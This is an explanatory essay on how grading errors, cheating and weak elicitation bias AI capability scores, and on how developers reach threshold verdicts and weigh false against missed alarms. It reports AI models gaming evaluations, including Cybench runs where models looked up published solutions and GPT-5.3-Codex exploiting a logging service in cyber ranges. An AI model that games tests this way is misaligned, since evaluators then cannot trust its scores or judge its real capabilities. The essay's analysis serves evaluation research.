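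Comparing two groups can also make the direction of a grading error easier to predict. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for assessing studies of how common workplace hazards are, says that misclassification can make the measured rate too high or too low, even if mistakes are equally likely for everyone. The same is true of a pass rate. But if mistakes are equally common in two groups, they usually make the difference between the groups look smaller. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives this rule for misclassified exposures and warns that it has exceptions.

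In the Active Site trial, the staff who judged the laboratory results didn't know which participants had used AI models, so they probably made mistakes at about the same rate in both groups. Such mistakes were more likely to hide a benefit from AI than to create a false one. In comparisons between agents, the error rates often differ, because a model judge tends to accept more of a strong agent's failures than a weak agent's.

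### How a calibration expires

A direct comparison with the target applies only to the models and conditions tested. The Center for AI Safety's model judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human graders' pass rate on older agents, but within a few model generations it was passing nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human graders did.

Even with fixed error rates, a grader can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one, so subtracting the weak model's error from the strong model's score would make that score less accurate. METR notes that cheating rates can also change with the prompts and the wording of the task, so an estimate of inflation from one harness may not apply in another.

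Evaluators can renew a calibration by having people check a sample of the new model's attempts. The sample size needed depends on how unevenly the mistakes split between false passes and false fails. If 15% of all attempts are false passes and 5% are false fails, the score is 10 points too high. Reviewers would need to check about 150 attempts for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the error is upward. If the shares are 11% and 9%, the score is only 2 points too high, and they would need to check about 3,900. The direction is hardest to establish when the net error is small, but a small error also matters least, unless the score is close to a threshold.

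### The range behind a 41.5% pass rate

In the Cybench study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the baseline pass rate was 41.5%, but 78 of the passes involved cheating. The honest pass rate would be between 26.1% (132 of 506 runs), if the models would have earned none of those 78 passes honestly, and 41.5%, if they would have earned all of them. Counting these passes could therefore make the reported rate too high, but not too low.

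Best achievable performance also depends on the elicitation gap, which here is how much better these models could have done on the same challenges with more than 30 minutes or a specialised harness. Nobody has measured this gap. If it is between 0 and 15 points, a range chosen purely for illustration, best achievable performance lies between 26.1% (no honest passes among the 78 and no gap) and 56.5% (all 78 honest and a 15-point gap). The reported 41.5% could then be up to about 15 points too high or too low.

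More runs of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because they wouldn't show what the models would have done without cheating or how much a better setup would have helped.

Even the range for honest performance may be too narrow, because it treats every failed run as a genuine failure. With honest work, the models might have passed some of the 89 runs in which they tried to cheat and still failed. The widest possible range assumes first that all the runs with cheating would have failed honestly, and then that all would have succeeded:

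| Instructions | All would have failed | All would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.1% | 59.1% |
| Standard rule against cheating | 36.0% | 54.7% |
| Severe rule against cheating | 34.4% | 42.9% |

The width of each range equals the share of runs with attempted cheating, so instructions that reduce cheating also narrow the range. If the instructions changed only how often the models cheated, and not how well they worked honestly, the honest rate would have to lie within all three ranges, which puts it between about 34% and 43%, allowing for the one model missing from the standard row. The reported 41.5% would then be at most about 7 points too high or 1 point too low. The assumption is strong, since a severe warning might also discourage legitimate research. The limits also contain random error.

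Closing the leak would be better than relying on instructions. An evaluator could repeat all 167 runs with attempted cheating, without access to published solutions. This would include the 89 failures, because repeating only the passes could lower the score but never raise it. If the models solved 60 of the 167, the score without cheating would be 37.9%. With the assumed gap of 0 to 15 points, best achievable performance would be between 37.9% and 52.9%. That range includes the reported figure, so the direction of the error would still be unknown. If an elicitation experiment then showed that the gap was 8 to 12 points, the range would shrink to between 45.9% and 49.9%, and the reported figure would be 4 to 8 points too low.

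Measuring the gap without rerunning anything could show the direction of the net error only in special cases. If the gap were more than 15.4 points, it would exceed the most that the 78 cheated passes could have inflated the score, so the reported score would be too low. If there were no gap and the failed runs were genuine failures, the score couldn't be too low. For anything in between, the evaluator also has to know how many of the cheated passes the model could have earned without cheating.

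Blocking internet access wouldn't remove solutions the models had memorised in training. New challenges would avoid that problem, but they would vary in difficulty, so the evaluator would need enough of them for a fair comparison.

### Which lower-bound claims hold

The lower-bound claim holds for a verified success on a faithful task. A success is verified if someone has checked how the model achieved it, not just whether its answer matched. A task is faithful if it includes the obstacles that matter in the real activity. One such success shows that the model can do the task with that setup, even if it fails on later attempts. Claude Mythos Preview's completions of The Last Ones support a lower-bound claim about small, undefended networks, but not about well-defended companies.

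Evaluators can also get a lower bound from a pass rate by auditing the passes. Chen and colleagues show that if at least a share ρ of the passes are genuine, the true rate is at least ρ times the pass rate, whatever happened in the failed attempts. On Cybench, 63% of the baseline passes showed no cheating, and 63% of the 41.5% pass rate is again 26.1%. If the audit caught every cheat, then apart from random error, the models could solve those challenges at least 26.1% of the time without looking up the solutions during the test. If one in ten of the apparently clean passes was undeserved, the bound would fall to 23.5%.

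An unaudited pass rate is not a lower bound on honest performance or on best achievable performance, because the unmeasured gain from better elicitation may be smaller than the unmeasured inflation. OpenAI's general statement that its evaluations are lower bounds may be true of many of its tests, but it needs evidence for each one. The deep research model's corrected score of 17.7% on professional-level hacking challenges is much more likely to be a lower bound than the original 29.6%.

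## Threshold verdicts and the cost of false alarms

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before launch, usually without knowing which way its test scores err. A capability threshold is normally a written description rather than a score. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the relevant threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this directly, so developers choose proxy tests, decide what score on each would be worrying, and ask outside experts to try the model. Senior staff then weigh the results and reach a verdict.

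### "Has crossed" and "cannot rule out"

"Has crossed" means that the model can do what the threshold describes, while "cannot rule out" means only that the tests haven't shown the model to be safely below the threshold. A model with a 5% chance of being over the threshold could get the second verdict but not the first.

| Model | Date | Level applied | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | Could not rule out the need for it |
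| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" of High capability |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule out High capability |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Meets the threshold |

In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic says its policy requires the stronger protections both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore has to show that a model is safe enough before it can go without those protections.

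Some later verdicts fall between yes and no. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model has "likely crossed" the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It adds that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no verdicts and more on an overall assessment of risk.

### Claude Opus 4: a result below the line

Anthropic's main evidence on Claude Opus 4 was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had said that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a gain of 80 points, would add significant risk.

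So the result was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That seems fair with such small groups. Both averages have a margin of 13 points, so the ratio could be from 1.3 to 6.3 at the extremes of those margins.

The trial also could hardly have confirmed the danger. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the treatment group would have given a ratio of 4 and a gain of 75 points, short of both danger thresholds.

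On another test, a long virology task, Opus 4 scored 83%, just above the 80% that Anthropic counted as evidence for ASL-3, but that score was generous because it counted only the best of five attempts. If single attempts varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average attempt would have scored slightly below 80%. On a different set of biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45% but got 81% when the best of 30 attempts counted. Anthropic used the average there because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right.

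Removing such inflation might have turned "cannot rule out" into "ruled out", at least on these two tests. It probably wouldn't have changed the safeguards at launch, because Anthropic had already decided, after releasing the previous model, to put the stronger protections on its next frontier model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary.

### ChatGPT agent: many small steps

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model that can search the web, run code and operate a browser. OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry, a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company argued that earlier models had been "on the cusp" and that several small improvements can together move a model over the threshold.

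Small upward errors can undermine an argument based on small improvements. OpenAI had reported that o3 with web access scored 43% on a test of mistakes in laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed additional contaminated results, o3 and every other model in the comparison, including ChatGPT agent, scored below the median expert.

The outside evidence was mixed too. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This is evidence that the agent searches better, but choosing questions that o3 tended to fail makes the improvement look larger than it would on a random set. On SecureBio's hard virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. Experts who spent several hours with it thought it could greatly help people with laboratory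 experience, but they found errors that could set someone back by months.

If ChatGPT agent had scored lower, OpenAI might reasonably have kept it in the same category as o3. However, the agent's better searching isn't just score inflation, because a novice may benefit from a model that finds and combines obscure papers the novice would have missed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: three tests to pass

OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses three tests as warning signs: professional capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench and a set of cyber ranges. OpenAI calls doing well on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because the ranges have no realistic defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the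 first model to pass all three, so OpenAI said it could no longer rule out High capability.

Of the four verdicts, this one looks the most vulnerable to inflated scores. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and it measured consistency with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that benchmark and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that difference is about three attempts, well within random error. OpenAI also used version 1.0 of the benchmark, whose grader could accept failed attacks. OpenAI doesn't publish the passing score, but if it was between 87% and 90%, a few false passes could have decided this part of the verdict.

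The cyber ranges showed a much larger improvement, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. But OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so the score shows little about how consistently the model succeeds. OpenAI checked for unintended solutions and found that GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited a logging service in two scenarios. After OpenAI closed the loophole, the model solved one of them as intended and failed the other, which tests whether an attacker can evade detection.

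Irregular's external tests showed less evidence of a jump. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of three categories, although the two models ran in different harnesses. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges.

Requiring a model to pass all three tests reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It will pass all three only about 73% of the time. A weaker model with a 30% chance on each test will pass all three less than 3% of the time.

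### GPT-6 Astra: flaws that nobody had published

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra meets the threshold.

Inflated benchmark scores are unlikely to explain this verdict. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it couldn't have memorised or looked up. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

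These successes are strong evidence that Astra can make such attacks, but the threshold is higher. A model can meet it in two ways. The first is to find and exploit new flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI describes successes against a few systems, and experts led some of those tests. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. If the verdict is wrong, the most likely reason is that OpenAI generalised too far from a few successes.

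### What a false alarm costs

Users lose legitimate work when a safeguard blocks it by mistake. Few developers publish how often this happens, but OpenAI measured the filters it built for ChatGPT agent. The first filter picks out conversations about biology, and a second model flags the ones it classifies as containing dangerous help. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous.

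The 35% comes from a set that OpenAI filled with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so it isn't the share of biologists whose work the filter blocks. In ordinary use, harmless requests would be easier to recognise, but there would be far more of them. If one biology conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, and the filter caught 84% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 84 dangerous conversations and 999 harmless ones in every 100,000, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes.

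Anthropic calls such mistakes "inevitable" in its ASL-3 report, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, but doesn't say how often. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to security. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

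A wrongly blocked request and a wrong threshold verdict are different mistakes. If Astra is at the Critical level, blocking some harmless work is a side effect of a correct verdict. If it isn't, OpenAI also restricts specialists unnecessarily, even when its filter correctly recognises what they are asking for.

Developers reduce this problem by making exceptions for people they trust. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its filters after checking their legitimacy, security and history. OpenAI asked frequent users of GPT-5.3-Codex's riskier security features to verify their identity, and sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. Researchers without an established employer may find it harder to get such access, though none of these documents measures that.

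The engineering is also expensive. Anthropic's security measures for ASL-3 include more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers has a "significant compute cost".

The Astra verdict also delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face intrusion as another reason for the delay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the intrusion and held back a large training run until 28 August. If the Astra verdict was a false alarm, it would therefore have caused only part of the delay.

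A precautionary rating can also carry over to later models. Seven months after the ChatGPT agent launch, OpenAI was still treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. A month later, it extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). If the first rating was a mistake, users of the later models may also have faced unnecessary safeguards, unless those models had crossed the threshold by then.

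### Warnings that people stop believing

Repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore a real one. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but the wording of the warnings makes it more likely. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote in its post on GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A reader could take Altman's statement as a finding and feel misled on learning that it was a precaution. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was "slightly confused" about how a model that reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

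Sensible precautions will often turn out to be unnecessary. If a developer restricts every model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold, nine in ten of those restrictions will be false alarms even if its estimates are perfect. People who take each warning as a claim that the model is over the threshold will think the developer has a poor record. Publishing the probability with each warning would at least let them judge that record fairly.

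### Missed alarms and the case for starting early

A missed alarm leaves a dangerous model with weaker protections. The harm could be much larger than any described above, and some of it would be permanent, because a company can't undo an epidemic or recall a stolen copy of a model. By contrast, a company can remove a filter it didn't need, as Anthropic said it might do for Claude Opus 4.

Still, a missed alarm leads to a catastrophe only if someone attempts an attack, the model makes the difference to whether it succeeds, and the missing safeguards would have stopped it. The expected cost of a missed alarm is therefore only a fraction of the cost of a catastrophe. If an unprotected model raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $1 billion. These figures are invented, and the real ones are extremely uncertain.

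Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that it added protections before it knew they were necessary because it wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice with real users to improve them. It also points out that verdicts take longer as models get closer to a threshold, so a developer that waits for proof before adding protections may already have released a dangerous model.

A false alarm does less harm if a model will soon cross the threshold anyway. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High in cybersecurity but expected later models to cross the line soon. GPT-5.3-Codex got a precautionary High rating less than three months later. If that rating was a false alarm, but a model six months later did cross the line, OpenAI only applied the safeguards six months early. The argument is weaker when no crossing is in sight, because a false alarm could then mean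 years of unnecessary restrictions.

### The probability at which to restrict

Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed alarm, both measured against the correct decision. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if the model is below the threshold. Not restricting it has an expected cost of pM. Restricting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)F < pM, which means when

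p > F/(F + M)

If a missed alarm costs nine times as much as a false one, the cut-off is 10%. If they cost the same, it is 50%. Two developers who agree that a model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold can therefore reach opposite verdicts:

| Relative costs | Cut-off | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of not restricting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 9F | 10% | 0.7F | 2.7F | Restrict |
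| M = F | 50% | 0.7F | 0.3F | Don't restrict |

More testing won't settle this disagreement unless it moves the probability below 10% or above 50%.

"Cannot rule out" doesn't give a probability, so it can't show whether the cut-off has been reached. Taken literally, it would justify restricting almost any model, because no test brings the probability to zero. In practice, developers seem to mean that the chance is too high to ignore. That is a sensible reason for precautions if missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, but readers can't check the reasoning without at least a rough probability and some idea of the harm from each error. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, speaking to TIME about Opus 4, described being unsure whether the company could rule out the risk, not how likely the risk was.

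The cut-off also depends on how much harm the restriction does and how well it works. Suppose a missed alarm does 100 units of harm. If a narrow filter does one unit of harm when the alarm is false, it is worth adding at a probability of about 1%. A long delay that does 25 units is worthwhile only above 20%. These figures assume that either restriction would prevent all 100 units of harm. A filter that prevented only half would need a probability of about 2%. OpenAI's response to Astra followed this pattern to some extent. When it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it paused the internal work that didn't meet its new security rules. It then released the model with restrictions that applied mostly to advanced security work.

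A developer can also use a temporary restriction to allow time for better tests. That works best when the tests could change the decision and the restriction is easy to lift.

### What happens when only one kind of error is corrected

Errors in a score affect the verdict by changing p. If all the possible true values are on one side of the threshold, the verdict doesn't depend on how harmful a wrong verdict would be. If they fall on both sides, the developer has to judge how likely the true value is to be in each part of the range.

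In a hypothetical example, a model scores 45% on a test, and the threshold is a best achievable score of 49%. False passes may have raised the score by 0 to 10 points, and weak elicitation may have lowered it by 0 to 10 points. The two errors are independent, and every size within those ranges is equally likely.

| Errors the developer corrects | Chance of being over 49% | Decision if M = 9F | Decision if M = F |
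|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18% | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| Only those that lower the score | 60% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Only those that raise it | 0% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

Correcting only for weak elicitation more than triples the estimated chance, so a developer with a 50% cut-off will restrict a model that it should have left alone. Correcting only for false passes makes the chance look like zero, so a developer with a 10% cut-off will leave a model unrestricted when it should have restricted it. Across many models, the first approach produces more false alarms and the second produces more missed alarms.

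OpenAI counted refusals as successes for both Astra and GPT-5.3-Codex. This correction protects against missing a model that has crossed the threshold, but a developer that uses it should also remove contaminated answers and wrongly scored passes.

The cut-off already allows for the greater harm of a missed alarm. Counting only the downward errors is often defended as the more careful choice, but a developer that inflates the probability and also uses a low cut-off counts the same concern twice. It may restrict models at a real probability of 2% while believing that it acts at 10%. It would do better to estimate the score as accurately as it can and then choose a low cut-off openly. Others can then dispute how it weighs the harms without also having to work out how much caution is hidden in the score.
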